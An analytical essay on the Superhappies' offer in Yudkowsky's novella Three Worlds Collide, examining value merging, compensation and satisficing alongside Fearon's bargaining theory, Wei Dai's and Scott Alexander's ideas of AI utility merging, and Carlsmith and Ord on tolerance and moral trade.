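# The Superhappies' offer in Three Worlds Collide and the merging of conflicting values

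## What do the three species want when they meet?

*Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009) is a science-fiction novella by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. It appeared in eight parts on the blog Overcoming Bias, starting on 30 January 2009. In the story, humans meet two alien species, and each of the three finds something unbearable in the way another lives. The Superhappies, the most advanced of the three, propose that all of them change what they want enough to share a civilisation.

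Yudkowsky wrote the story "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics". Metaethics studies what moral claims mean and what could make them true, and a naturalistic metaethics answers those questions by appealing only to the world that science can investigate. The term is also used more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), it usually means that moral facts are natural facts and hold regardless of what anyone believes or feels about them.

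Yudkowsky's own version, which he had already set out in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), does not fit that definition neatly. He argued that "should" stands for a very large computation that human brains carry out, not for an extra property of events. The computation covers who survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else that nobody can write down in full. A creature with a different brain would run a different computation. In the novella, the Ship's Confessor, an officer whose job is to keep the crew sane, tells the ship's leader, Lord Akon, that the aliens "are not asking the same question we are". If this is right, no argument, however good, will bring the three species to agree, and they are left with force, separation or some kind of deal. A reader who thinks that morality binds every rational mind will instead conclude that at least two of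 the three species are mistaken.

### Three ships at a nova

Ships in the story travel by starlines, wormholes that open near stars. A nova makes every starline connected to its star flare up, and three civilisations that have never met each send a ship to look. *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the opening part, begins with a note that AI never worked in this future, so the parties are living species with evolved minds.

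The Babyeaters are crystalline creatures who arrive first and send the humans a huge archive about themselves. The crew learns from it that a Babyeater parent may spawn a hundred children and that the adults eat all but about one of them. The children are sentient: they talk, play and try out ideas, and they run from their parents when they are about to be eaten. A child's brain is a hard crystal that resists digestion, and the ship's engineer thinks a child takes about a month to die after being eaten.

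The crew's expert on aliens reconstructs how this came about. The Babyeaters' ancestors took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and they kept the tribe's young together in one pen. Each parent gained by adding more offspring, but the tribe could not feed them all, and more of its young survived in good condition if the adults culled some. So the tribe punished any parent who hid a child or was lenient with its own. Honour, friendship and loyalty later grew out of the same emotions. The Babyeater word for "good" literally means eating children, and "wrong" shares a symbol with "mercy".

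Babyeaters love their children, and they see overcoming that love to eat them as the central sacrifice of a decent life. They could have used technology to limit themselves to one birth but chose not to. They also send the humans a long, careful argument for eating their own children, claiming in part that heavy culling speeds up evolution. Yet they have never tried spawning thousands to speed it up further, although the crew's expert on aliens thinks their bioengineering could easily manage it. The evolutionary argument is therefore a rationalisation, and the eating matters to them for its own sake. They are otherwise peaceable. Their last war killed everyone who rejected the scientific method, and they have fought none since they finished adopting it.

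The Superhappies store genes and thoughts in a single chemical system, and they talk and share thoughts by having sex. Once they had the technology, they abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves, and they now devote themselves to pleasure. They do not lie, and they have no crime or war. They also feel what others feel, including pain, since nobody designed this ability to exclude it. When the crew of their ship learns about the Babyeater children, the shared suffering disables all but three officers, who belong to a tradition of setting emotion aside in an emergency. One of them, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, speaks for the ship from then on.

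She mentions in passing that if the Superhappies met a species they could not "repair", they would edit their own empathy, replacing the shared pain with an urge to relieve suffering. This would stop their own pain without changing anyone else, but they would rather end the pain at its source.

Humans in the story still permit all three things that the Superhappies have abolished, partly by choice. The Confessor, who is more than five hundred years old, remembers the first biotechnology and says that humanity nearly took the Superhappies' path. Akon argues to the Lady 3rd that her people hurt when others hurt, and would feel less like the people they want to be if they did not, so they too must sometimes prefer pain to pleasure, as humans do. She replies that her species simply never thought to design its empathy to exclude pain, and he falls back on saying that people chose this and want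 it. When the Confessor later asks him whether he would like a life free of pain and full of sex, Akon answers, "Not... really", and finds little to add. Human values have also moved a long way from those of present-day readers without any alien influence. Akon's contemporaries live for centuries and have legalised non-consensual sex, a change that so appalled the Confessor's generation that they came close to attempting a coup.

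### Who could force whom

The humans could defeat the Babyeaters. The Babyeater ship's power source is about a tenth as strong as the human ship's, and the human pilot is confident of breaking any shield the Babyeaters could raise. The crew also judges that the Babyeaters could not wipe out humanity even in a surprise attack.

The humans would have no chance in a fight against the Superhappies. The human ship's programmer estimates that the Superhappies think 15 to 30 times as fast as humans, based on the short delay before each reply, which grows in proportion to the reply's length. Their ship feeds on the debris of the nova and grows by 2 per cent an hour, enough to split in two every 35 hours. If every copy did the same, one ship would become nearly thirty in a week. The expert on aliens suspects that they have been in space for only about twenty years, which would mean that their lead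 is also growing. These are hurried guesses from thin evidence, but nobody on board disputes that the humans would lose. Fleeing would not help, because faster ships would follow, and the crew knows of no way to close an open starline.

### The same complaint, twice

Before the Superhappies appear, the humans cannot agree on what to do about the Babyeaters. Several want to invade and rescue the children, but the rescued children would grow up wanting to eat their own. Someone suggests altering the Babyeaters' genes so that they bear one child at a time, and the expert replies that the altered Babyeaters would grow up loathing themselves and that killing them would be kinder. Persuasion looks hopeless and might be worse if it worked, since Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness and would hunt one another to extinction if they came to see eating children as a crime. The remaining choices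 are to exterminate the species, keep it under guard forever, or leave it alone while the children go on dying. Akon tells the Lady 3rd that his crew has found no acceptable option. He has also refused to fire on the Babyeater ship because it did not fire on his, reasoning from the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation.

The crew later forms its best plan from suggestions by the whole ship. The humans would ask the Superhappies to alter the minds of living Babyeater children so that they never want to eat babies. They would sterilise the adults, imprison those who resisted and, if prison cost too much, kill most of them. Akon thinks this "not too bad" until he considers how humans would be treated under an analogous plan.

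By then the Superhappies have already made their complaint about humanity, and it follows the human complaint about the Babyeaters step by step.

| | Humans on the Babyeaters | Superhappies on humans |
|---|---|---|
| What the adults defend | Eating most of their children, as the root of all goodness | Pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, as part of a life they chose |
| What the children do | Run away and protest | Call for the pain to stop |
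| Why the adults' view does not settle it | Children have not yet developed the adult feelings | Children do not hold the adult theories about pain |
| What the outsiders want | To change the Babyeaters so that children stop suffering | To change humans so that children stop suffering |

An officer who wants to rescue the Babyeater children asks whether it would be right to eat human children merely because the Babyeaters wished to. Everyone at the table knows it would not. The Lady 3rd relies on the same principle, that adults' wishes don't justify children's suffering, when she says that a child in pain does not "contemplate its meaning" and that her people will send 65,536 ships to help such a child if they must. Anyone who accepts the officer's argument needs a reason to reject hers. Being used to children's pain is not enough, because the Babyeaters could defend eating their children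 the same way.

The obvious candidate is the degree of suffering, since a broken finger hurts far less than being digested for a month. The novelist Peter Watts reviewed the story while it was still coming out, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009), and one of his commenters argued that the Babyeaters are simply wrong, while the Superhappies overreact to mild suffering and fail to recognise a value system as good as their own. Watts answered that "mild" and "extreme" depend on what a person is used to. Two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall to one man and misery to another. Humans who judge everyone else by their own scale are doing what the Superhappies do.

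His reply has some force against the word "mild", but it doesn't address another difference, which the characters never raise. Most human children who break a finger grow up and can then decide whether a life with such pain was worth having, while ninety-nine in a hundred Babyeater children never reach adulthood. Humans can therefore claim a kind of retrospective consent that the Babyeaters cannot. This consent may carry less weight with the Superhappies. When Akon says that humans chose their way of life, the Lady 3rd answers that this "matters less to our values than to yours".

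### Putting the conflict into numbers

The Superhappies describe what each species wants as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. *Utility function*, an entry on the website LessWrong, uses ice cream as an example. If someone assigns 8 to chocolate, 5 to vanilla and 0 to no ice cream, an even chance of chocolate or nothing is worth half of 8, or 4, so this person would prefer to have vanilla for certain. If the chance of chocolate rises to 70 per cent, the gamble is worth 5.6 and the person would choose it over vanilla. The numbers therefore represent how strong a preference is as well as its direction. They have no natural unit, however, because multiplying all of them by ten leaves every choice the same.

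The theory has no standard for which things are right to want, so it treats a taste for chocolate and a taste for eating children the same way. It does require consistency, which real minds may lack. Yudkowsky wrote in *The Meaning of Right* that he was not a consistent maximiser of expected utility. Speaking of the utility function of all humankind is an even bigger simplification, because it treats billions of people who disagree as one agent.

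CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* defines a Pareto improvement as a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Martin Osborne's teaching notes, *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, give the example of two people, one with a banana and the other with an apple, who each value the other's fruit twice as much as their own. If they swap, both gain by their own tastes, without either having to adopt the other's.

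The three species at the nova can't make such a simple swap. Humans and Superhappies care what happens to Babyeater children, and Superhappies also care what happens to human children. If each species cared only about its own affairs, all three could go home and lose nothing. The Babyeaters would see it as a catastrophe if they were stopped from eating their children, though humans and Superhappies would see it as a gain. Abolishing human pain would please the Superhappies, but most of the crew thinks it would damage humanity. Neither change is a Pareto improvement by itself. A package of changes might be, if whoever gives something up gets enough in return. The Superhappies base their offer on this idea, proposing that all three species change and that each receive compensation for the changes it makes.

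Akon is inclined to accept. Yudkowsky had written two endings, and he told readers of the fifth part, *Three Worlds Decide*, that the second would be the true one only if someone proposed its solution in the comments before the next instalment. In the Normal Ending, humanity undergoes the change, after many people have killed themselves to avoid it. In the True Ending, the Confessor stuns Akon, and the crew blows up the star of the human colony Huygens, killing fifteen billion people. This permanently cuts the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity while leaving them able to reach the Babyeaters.

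## What exactly do the Superhappies offer?

Both endings depend on a speech of roughly 350 words that the Lady 3rd gives in *Three Worlds Decide*, after Akon asks what her people could do with humans or Babyeaters. She hesitates because she thinks the humans should work out their own proposal before hearing hers. They have none, so she tells him what the Superhappies are "currently planning". Two programs, one in its ninth version and the other in its sixteenth, translate her words, so a term like "utility function" may only be the nearest human match for what she means.

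### Good enough for everyone

She opens with a general rule that the three species should combine and compromise their utility functions "until we mutually satisfice", with compensation for every change demanded. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in 1956, joining "satisfy" and "suffice". To satisfice is to decide what would be good enough and take an option that meets that standard, without searching for the best one. Simon was describing decisions where people cannot find the best option because they know too little or the calculation is too big. A house seller who sets a minimum price and takes the first bid above it is satisficing.

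A settlement among three species has to meet three minimums. Suppose each species scores every possible settlement from 0 to 100 and has a minimum of 60. A settlement that scores 62, 65 and 70 passes, and so does one that scores 60, 60 and 95. The rule does not favour either, although the species that scores the second at 95 would prefer it. The Lady 3rd never says where anyone's minimum lies or who decides whether a settlement meets it.

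A further difficulty arises when the parties can alter each other's minds. A house seller may end up content because a better bid came in, or because someone persuaded the seller to accept less. Similarly, a species in this deal may end up content because its circumstances improved, or because the Superhappies changed what it is content with. The last sentence of the speech allows for both, since it promises that all three species will "satisfice each other's values" at the end of the procedure, when none of them will have quite the values it has now.

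### The terms

The Babyeaters must eat their children only before the children become sentient. The Lady 3rd suggests altering the children's development so that self-awareness comes after the hunt. The young would still flee, scream and even voice simple objections, but they would not be sentient. Akon thinks this sounds almost compassionate. Because the Babyeaters would keep the hunt and everything visible about it, the plan also avoids the self-loathing that his crew's expert had predicted if they were altered to have one child at a time.

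She then explains what the Babyeaters will get in return, and the humans at the table freeze. In her view, humans and Superhappies both owe the Babyeaters something because both want them to change, so both will compensate them by "adopting Babyeater values". Both will have more babies than they do now and eat most of them shortly before the babies would become self-aware. She expects the Babyeaters to reject the arrangement anyway, in which case her people will impose it by force, but she hopes humankind will be "more reasonable".

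The Lady 3rd next demands that both humans and Babyeaters give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In exchange, the Superhappies will come to want pleasures obtained in more complex ways, learn to make art that the others find pleasing, and acquire a sense of humour. They will do this only if the total amount of their pleasure does not fall significantly and they do not have to lie. The condition about lying restricts them more than it seems to, because she had earlier listed humour, modesty and fiction as cases where humans say things they don't believe. Superhappy jokes would presumably have to exclude irony and tall stories, and she does not offer to take up fiction at all.

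She finishes by offering a gift, "untranslatable 2", the translator's placeholder for something that Superhappies, unlike humans, do during sex. The crew guesses that it involves sharing thoughts directly. She believes it would enhance what humans call love and let the two species have sex using mechanical aids, which her people "greatly desire". She phrases this offer as a request, although earlier she had said "must".

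| | Gives up | Takes on | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating sentient children; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Children who become self-aware only after the hunt | Two neighbouring species that also eat most of their infants; Superhappy art and humour |
| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Extra infants, most of them eaten just before sentience | An end to the Babyeater children's suffering; Superhappies with more complex pleasures, art and humour; a form of shared thought |
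| Superhappies | Nothing named, provided their total pleasure holds up | Extra infants, most of them eaten just before sentience; more complex pleasures, art, and humour without lying | An end to Babyeater and human pain, which they feel as their own; sex with humans |

The Superhappies would mostly add to what they already have. The clause that most burdens the other two species would require no change from the Superhappies, because they already live by it.

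### Changing the world, the conduct or the wish

The Lady 3rd's offer includes three kinds of change without distinguishing them, so its terms seem more alike than they are. Three ways of stopping a man from smoking show the difference. Taking cigarettes off the shelves changes the outcomes open to him. Fining him changes his behaviour, though he still wants to smoke. Ridding him of the craving changes what he wants, which is value modification.

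Delaying the children's sentience mainly changes the outcome. The adults could hunt as they always have, with the same desires, and only the children would be different. She introduces it as a compromise of Babyeater values, though, and whether it is one depends on what the Babyeaters care about. In *Seq Rerun Three Worlds Decide*, a later discussion of the chapter on LessWrong, one reader points out that they want to feel pain when they eat children they love, because the pain is part of the sacrifice. If the sacrifice counts only when the victim is sentient, an infant that isn't yet sentient is no substitute. The Superhappies would then have to alter the adults too, or leave them with a ceremony they considered meaningless.

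The infant-eating term changes human desires more drastically than any other part of the offer. The Lady 3rd speaks of adopting values, and in the Normal Ending, Akon expects the altered humans to regret having left infants' bodies uneaten, so they will want to eat them. Humans could in principle eat infants without wanting to, and one commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* assumed they would, predicting that people who went through with the deal would at first be seriously depressed about having to kill their own children.

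The clause on pain covers bodily pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, which differ in kind. Bodily pain is a sensation, and a person could lose it and still believe that it had a proper place in life. Embarrassment is harder to remove by itself because it comes from caring how one appears to others. Heartbreak usually comes from wanting someone who does not want you, or no longer does. A reader of *Three Worlds Collide* proposed avoiding romantic trouble by removing the human capacity to fall out of love, along with the preference for monogamy and heterosexuality. The reader meant this as an easy fix, but it would change much of what people want from one another.

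The Superhappies' promise to "change to desire" more complex pleasures is plainly a promise to change their own values. To make art for human taste, they need only change their behaviour, as a sculptor can work to a client's taste without sharing it. Humour falls somewhere between a change in behaviour and a change in values, because a creature that tells jokes but finds nothing funny doesn't really have a sense of humour. Untranslatable 2 would give humans a new ability, and nobody in the story knows how using it would affect their other desires.

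Treaties between human states usually govern outcomes and behaviour. A government that accepts a fishing quota agrees to catch less, but its fishermen don't have to stop wanting fish. The Superhappies do not treat changing someone's wants as a special kind of demand. Yudkowsky explained in a comment on the story that they seem not to share the human attachment to one's current personality or to individual free will. He wrote that, as far as they understand it, they are "just trading utilons with us" (a utilon is a unit of utility) and offering a good deal.

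### Paying in the other side's currency

How good the Superhappies' offer is depends on whose values we judge it by. The Lady 3rd says that their civilisation will gain utility "in your sight" which it did not have before. This compares Superhappy society before and after the change, so we need to judge both by the same standard. That standard must be the present values of the humans and Babyeaters she is addressing, since those are the only values they have.

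Suppose that, by present human values, losing pain and the rest and taking up infant-eating is a loss of 30 units. If the Superhappies' new art and humour, the shared thought and the rescue of the Babyeater children together add 40, humans come out 10 ahead. If they add only 5, humans end up 25 worse off. The Lady 3rd's standard at least rules out scoring the deal by the values people hold afterwards. That would make the test useless, because anyone able to rewrite human wants could make humans delighted with any terms. But she promises only that there will be compensation for each change, not that it will make up for the loss.

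Each species compensates the others by becoming more like what they approve of, rather than by handing over goods or territory. These changes have value only to a species that cares how its neighbours live.

The Babyeaters care whether other species eat their children, as their long plea to the humans showed, and in a rare branch of their science fiction the monsters are aliens who don't. Humans are much less interested in reforming the Superhappies. The Confessor tells Akon that Superhappy civilisation is not hateful to humans, and one reader of *Three Worlds Decide* argued that by human morality the Superhappies need not change at all. If that is right, much of what the Superhappies offer humanity in return for giving up pain is something humans never asked for. Humans do badly want the Babyeater children rescued, but the Superhappies intend to do that anyway.

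The Superhappies' offer to take on others' values also depends only loosely on consent. In the comments on the True Ending of *Three Worlds Collide*, a reader asked why the Superhappies would adopt part of Babyeater morality when their talks with the Babyeaters had failed. Yudkowsky replied, "They're being nice." So the Superhappies change themselves because they are changing someone else, not to get agreement, much as a state that takes a field for a railway pays the farmer whether or not the farmer wanted to sell.

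Another reader in the same discussion asked how the Superhappies could think their payment adequate when the Babyeaters had turned it down. This reader wanted the Superhappies to keep raising it until they found a package the Babyeaters would accept, even if the Superhappies would refuse that package themselves, so that the two sides could negotiate between the two offers. This is a good objection, because compensation measured by the Babyeaters' own values should take some account of what they say it is worth. But their refusal doesn't prove the payment inadequate, since a party that hopes for more has a reason to refuse a fair price, and some Babyeaters may think no price high enough. The humans had planned to give the Babyeaters nothing. Akon admits to his crew that they "weren't exactly thinking about how to compensate them".

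### A starting point with no second round

The Lady 3rd calls her proposal the obvious starting point for "further negotiations", but no negotiations follow. When Akon nods at the end, she asks whether he has agreed, and he says he was only acknowledging her. She urges him to think quickly because children are dying in the meantime. His crew spends the time before her next call discussing whether humanity could escape and what would be lost by escaping, and nobody drafts a counter-offer. When she calls back for an answer, Akon, who believes the Superhappies have cooperated as fairly as they could, says he is inclined to accept.

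He mentions that humanity may have other things to ask for when its representatives meet hers, and she says her people will be well disposed to such requests. Neither of them changes any of the terms. After her ship has destroyed the Babyeater vessel, she tells him that her people will deal with the Babyeaters first, which should take several weeks, and then with humankind.

Readers have since proposed terms that Akon did not. One commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* suggested that humans keep the ability to feel pain but have it switched off by default, unless they choose to turn it on. This addresses the Lady 3rd's strongest argument, since a child who had never considered the meaning of pain would never feel any. The Superhappies would still share whatever pain adults chose. They could tolerate that if necessary, because the Lady 3rd has already said that they would edit their own empathy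 if they met a species they could not repair. But they would prefer not to edit it, and Akon gives them no reason to.

The reader who thought the Superhappies need not change proposed a smaller trade. Humans would lose only bodily pain and the most severe anxiety and depression, and would receive untranslatable 2, while the Superhappies stayed as they are. Both sides might well prefer this to the original offer, though it doesn't address what either owes the Babyeaters. Someone else wanted individuals of all three species to be free to choose or refuse each modification, whereas the Superhappies' offer applies to each species as a whole. Individual choice would suit adult humans, but it would not help a Babyeater child, because the child's parents would make the choice.

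A reader in *Seq Rerun Three Worlds Decide* also suggested changing the order of the clauses, wishing that Akon had asked for untranslatable 2 before discussing anything else. The reader thought that if humans could feel their children's pain directly, they might come to see the Superhappies' point while keeping human values, and that Babyeater adults with the same ability might soon give up the hunt. The same reader would have put whole populations into stasis while small groups worked out the details. Another replied that the Superhappies don't want to spread shared suffering, even as a step towards ending it, and would want to go straight to the pleasure. The reply also noted that the Babyeaters want to feel the pain of their sacrifice, which makes it doubtful that more pain would stop them.

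### The deal carried out

In the Normal Ending, the Superhappies send an ambassadorial ship close behind the returning humans in case humanity has "any urgent requests", which gives humanity a chance to reopen the terms. The human government is hiding the suicides that followed news of the pact, so it does not let the ship land or give it the keys to the human network.

The Superhappies change themselves first, before their fleet reaches Earth some weeks later. The only Superhappy ship Akon had seen before was a pulsating mass of tentacles, the ugliest ship he had ever come across. The new ships are made of gently shifting iridescent crystal, and he judges that a human and a Babyeater would both find them beautiful. He supposes that the Superhappies' sense of beauty is already "an intersection of three worlds' tastes". The Lady 3rd had promised in her speech only that her people would learn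 to make art that others liked, but they now seem to like it themselves.

The order of events fits the compensation rule. Akon sees the ships while he still has his old eyes and values, so this part of humanity's compensation satisfies its original values, as promised, if only for a few minutes. The word "intersection" suggests that the Superhappies looked for designs that all three species would enjoy, and there may be many such designs for a ship. The three species had no such overlap on the treatment of children. The Babyeaters wanted to eat children who could talk, the other two species could not bear it, and none of the three had wanted to eat infants just before they became sentient.

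The ending does not show most of the other terms being carried out, so readers don't learn whether the Superhappies have begun to eat their infants or tell jokes, or what has become of the Babyeaters. Long tendrils reach down from the ships into the crowded streets, and one stops at Akon's balcony and opens a door. He steps inside without being forced. On the way up he pinches his arm hard, to feel pain once more, and cries. The story then says that he lived happily ever after, and ends without showing what a changed human is like.

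## Why merge values instead of fighting, trading or living apart?

The Superhappies propose to change what three species want, which is a drastic way to settle a dispute. States and companies with conflicting aims usually fight, trade, or divide the territory and live apart. All of these were at least conceivable at the nova, so the plan needs an argument that merging would do better. The usual argument starts from the fact that war is wasteful.

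### What a war throws away

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why sensible leaders ever fight. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war ends in.

His example is two players dividing $100. They keep the money if they agree on a split. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. A player who fights wins $50 on average and is left with $30 after paying the $20, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

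In general, suppose A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cause losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, measured as shares of the prize. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, which are their fallbacks if they make no deal. Any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better than war for both. This range has width *a* + *b*, the total losses from the war, so there is always some room for a bargain if fighting causes losses. The result assumes that there is a single true probability that A would win, that neither side likes gambling with its own survival, and that the prize can be divided into shares of any size.

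Wars happen anyway, and Fearon gives two main reasons. One is private information. If each player is certain of winning, fighting looks worth $80 to both, and no split of $100 satisfies them. They could tell each other how strong they are, but each gains by exaggerating, so neither can simply believe the other. The other reason is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. A declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state can't guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later, even if both would prefer a lasting deal to a war now.

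Fearon also considers whether indivisible prizes, such as the Spanish throne, can explain war, but he finds this explanation weaker because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. They could also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. A coin toss could settle who gets a throne if both sides could commit to accepting the result.

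Fearon's result offers little comfort to the humans at the nova. Suppose the Superhappies have a 99 per cent chance of winning a war, but fighting it would lose them the equivalent of 4 per cent of what is at stake. They would refuse any deal that gave them less than 95 per cent, so every bargain that both sides prefer to war is close to what the Superhappies want. Their empathy may improve the humans' position, because they would feel the suffering of the people they fought, which would make war much worse for them than their military losses alone.

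Private information matters little here, since the Superhappies do not lie and the crew does not doubt that humanity would lose a war. Commitment is a harder problem because the Superhappies' lead is probably growing, so if they later asked for more, humanity would be less able to refuse than it is now.

### Companies, contracts and paperclips

In *trade or merge?*, a post to the SL4 mailing list half a year before the novella appeared, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared cooperation between AIs to cooperation between companies. Two companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and staff pursue their own interests instead of the owners'.

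Dai argued that AIs could merge without that drawback. Two of them would build a third and hand over all their information and physical assets. Its utility function would be a weighted average of theirs, with the weight setting how much each original AI's utility counts. Both would check the new AI as they built it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. After the merger, there would be no separate parties left to bargain with each other and no employees with private agendas.

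Dai suggested that a group of minds that cannot fuse could instead all adopt one combined utility function, as long as someone, perhaps a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the change. The process might stop when only two such groups remained, because no third party would be left to check them.

The Superhappies' offer resembles this second scheme but asks for less, since the three species would come to share some wants without all acting on a single function. They also have nobody to do the checking. In the Normal Ending, the Superhappies change first, and Akon can see that their taste in ships has changed but cannot inspect the rest of their values.

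Dai also objected that the idea seems to treat a mind as a machine for pursuing fixed goals, a view Dai had argued against elsewhere. Dai answered that a mind might first deal with whatever does not fit this picture, such as open philosophical questions, and then maximise only its remaining goals. The humans at the nova have not done this. Akon can barely say why he wants to keep pain, and he would be merging values that he has not finished working out.

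In *The Hour I First Believed*, an April Fools' Day essay about God and superintelligence, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) describes a similar deal called a "values handshake". Instead of fighting, superintelligences (minds far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task) merge into one agent that serves the values of each. Alexander imagines a meeting between an AI built by humans, which wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and one built by aliens in the Andromeda galaxy, which wants to turn it into thumbtacks.

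If a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI went to war, either could lose and be wiped out. Even the winner would have used resources on weapons that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks, and it might be too weak afterwards to resist a third party. The loser might also do something desperate, such as destroying the universe. If both can predict how the war would go, there is little point in fighting it. For example, if they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning, both could rewrite themselves as one new superintelligence that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

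Fearon's arithmetic shows why both might accept. If each AI would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the universe by going to war, the paperclip AI can expect 50 per cent from fighting and the thumbtack AI 30 per cent, so both do better with any paperclip share between 50 and 70 per cent. Both 60–40 and 52–48 are in that range, and Fearon's result gives no reason to prefer either. The 60–40 mix is attractive because it gives each AI what the war would have given it on average, without the destruction.

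*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence. It argues that they would do better to split what is at stake roughly in proportion to their strength, but that there is still a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. A handshake deals with those problems directly. A state can break a treaty after signing it, but the paperclip AI can't go back on the handshake because it no longer exists once it has rewritten itself. The two AIs still need enough information to trust each other and agree on the odds before they begin.

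Alexander thinks the merged AI would also do better than a treaty giving each side half the universe. It could face any attacker as a single force, and it could put every resource to its best use. For example, two regions might each hold 100 tons of material. A ton from one region makes ten paperclips or two thumbtacks, and a ton from the other makes two paperclips or ten thumbtacks. If a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI each take half of each region, they produce 600 paperclips and 600 thumbtacks. A merged AI could make 1,000 of each.

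The two AIs could also reach 1,000 without merging, by swapping their unsuitable halves. Apart from better defence, the advantage of merging is that they don't have to negotiate or police the swap. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity will reach a very good future, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible and trading to use very few resources compared with the gains. If they are right, merging loses much of its advantage over trade. Dai's argument works best for parties that can rebuild themselves but can't write a contract they can rely on.

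### Why not leave each other alone?

Many readers would prefer a partition, which divides space or resources so that each party can follow its own values in its own share. On TV Tropes' *Headscratchers / Three Worlds Collide*, a page where readers discuss puzzles in the story, someone asks why no species proposes this. The Babyeaters would eat their children, the Superhappies would avoid pain, humans would carry on as they are, and none would interfere within the others' borders. The reader accepts that a single species could ruin the plan by refusing to respect those borders, but sees no reason why the other two shouldn't at least offer peace.

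One reply is that all three species consider the others irredeemably evil. That is an exaggeration, since the Confessor does not find Superhappy civilisation hateful. A more interesting reply is that live-and-let-live species may well exist but would avoid contact with anyone who doesn't share that attitude, so explorers would be more likely to meet species that meddle.

Dividing the universe suits the paperclip and thumbtack AIs fairly well. The paperclip AI would like the other half too, but it considers a thumbtack no worse than a bare rock. Humans and Superhappies both consider a Babyeater child being digested much worse than a bare rock. Suppose the Superhappies value each of their own worlds at +10, each Babyeater world at −50 and each human world at −5. A border removes none of the negative value, and the negative total grows as the other species settle more planets.

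The Babyeaters would not be reliable neighbours either. *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* describes their rare stories about aliens who spare their young, in which the aliens are monsters who must be completely exterminated. Babyeater culture also punishes those who fail to punish wrongdoers, which would make it hard for them to leave a merciful species alone if they had the power to intervene.

The Superhappies could tolerate living apart from humanity, since the Lady 3rd admits that they could edit their empathy. Their refusal to leave humanity alone is therefore a choice, which weakens any claim that human pain forces them to act.

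The edit does not settle the matter, because the Superhappies would still have an urge to relieve pain and so would still want human children to stop hurting. It also would not help the children. A man who cannot bear the screams from next door can buy earplugs, but if he thinks a child is being tortured there, earplugs will not help the child. The humans could similarly blunt their own feelings about the Babyeaters, but the children in the pens would still suffer.

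In the True Ending, humanity separates itself from the Superhappies by blowing up Huygens, though the Superhappies never agree to this. Humans keep their own way of life and leave the Superhappies to intervene among the Babyeaters, as humans had wanted.

### When a neighbour may interfere

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a more ordinary kind of border in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and spend their money filling garages and warehouses with boxes of them. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does people who collect stamps or listen to noise music.

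Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do in their own space a "meddling preference". Some interference is still justified, such as stopping someone from torturing a child at home, or crossing a country's border to stop some abuses inside it. Such interference often prevents a worse violation of somebody else's boundaries. Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky had his humans meet a species that eats conscious, suffering children, when he could have chosen one that merely spent its resources on paperclips. If a human woke up among peaceful paperclip-makers who did not suffer, Carlsmith thinks the human should probably leave them mostly alone.

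This view supports the offer's rescue of the Babyeater children but counts against abolishing embarrassment and heartbreak in human adults, who can decide such things for themselves. Human children's bodily pain is a harder case, because liberal societies let parents expose children to some pain but forbid them to inflict a great deal, and the Superhappies dispute where that line falls. Carlsmith concedes that liberalism is not neutral, since drawing its lines depends on particular human values.

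Merging and tolerance differ most over the Babyeaters' wish that other species eat their young. By Carlsmith's standard this is a meddling preference, and humans have no obligation to accommodate it. In a merged utility function, one built from those of several agents, it counts like any other preference unless somebody removes it first, which is how humans end up with a duty to eat infants. A defender of the offer can reply that the human wish to save Babyeater children also concerns how another species lives, so humans can't reject the Babyeaters' wish merely on that ground. The liberal answer is that only the human wish protects a victim. This is a good answer by human standards, but the Babyeaters would not accept it.

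Tolerance also requires groups to respect each other's boundaries. Carlsmith suggests that, in the world as Yudkowsky imagines it, a group will do this only if hard power or its own ethics stop it from crossing them. Many of the practical benefits of tolerance arise when groups of roughly equal strength gain by living in peace. Carlsmith is reluctant to dismiss those benefits for humans and future AIs, since the two may pass through stages of comparable power. At the nova, however, humans have almost no power over the Superhappies, whose ethics do not treat a species' way of life as its private business.

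### Buying a better world

Groups can trade with each other and still remain separate. In a moral trade, people exchange things to make the world better by their own standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, which takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord's article *Moral Trade* (2015), gives a simple example. Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about littering, so he agrees to recycle if she stops dropping litter. Both now think the world has improved, and Bob need not care about recycling any more than he did before. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued similarly in 2013 for compromise between rival value systems.

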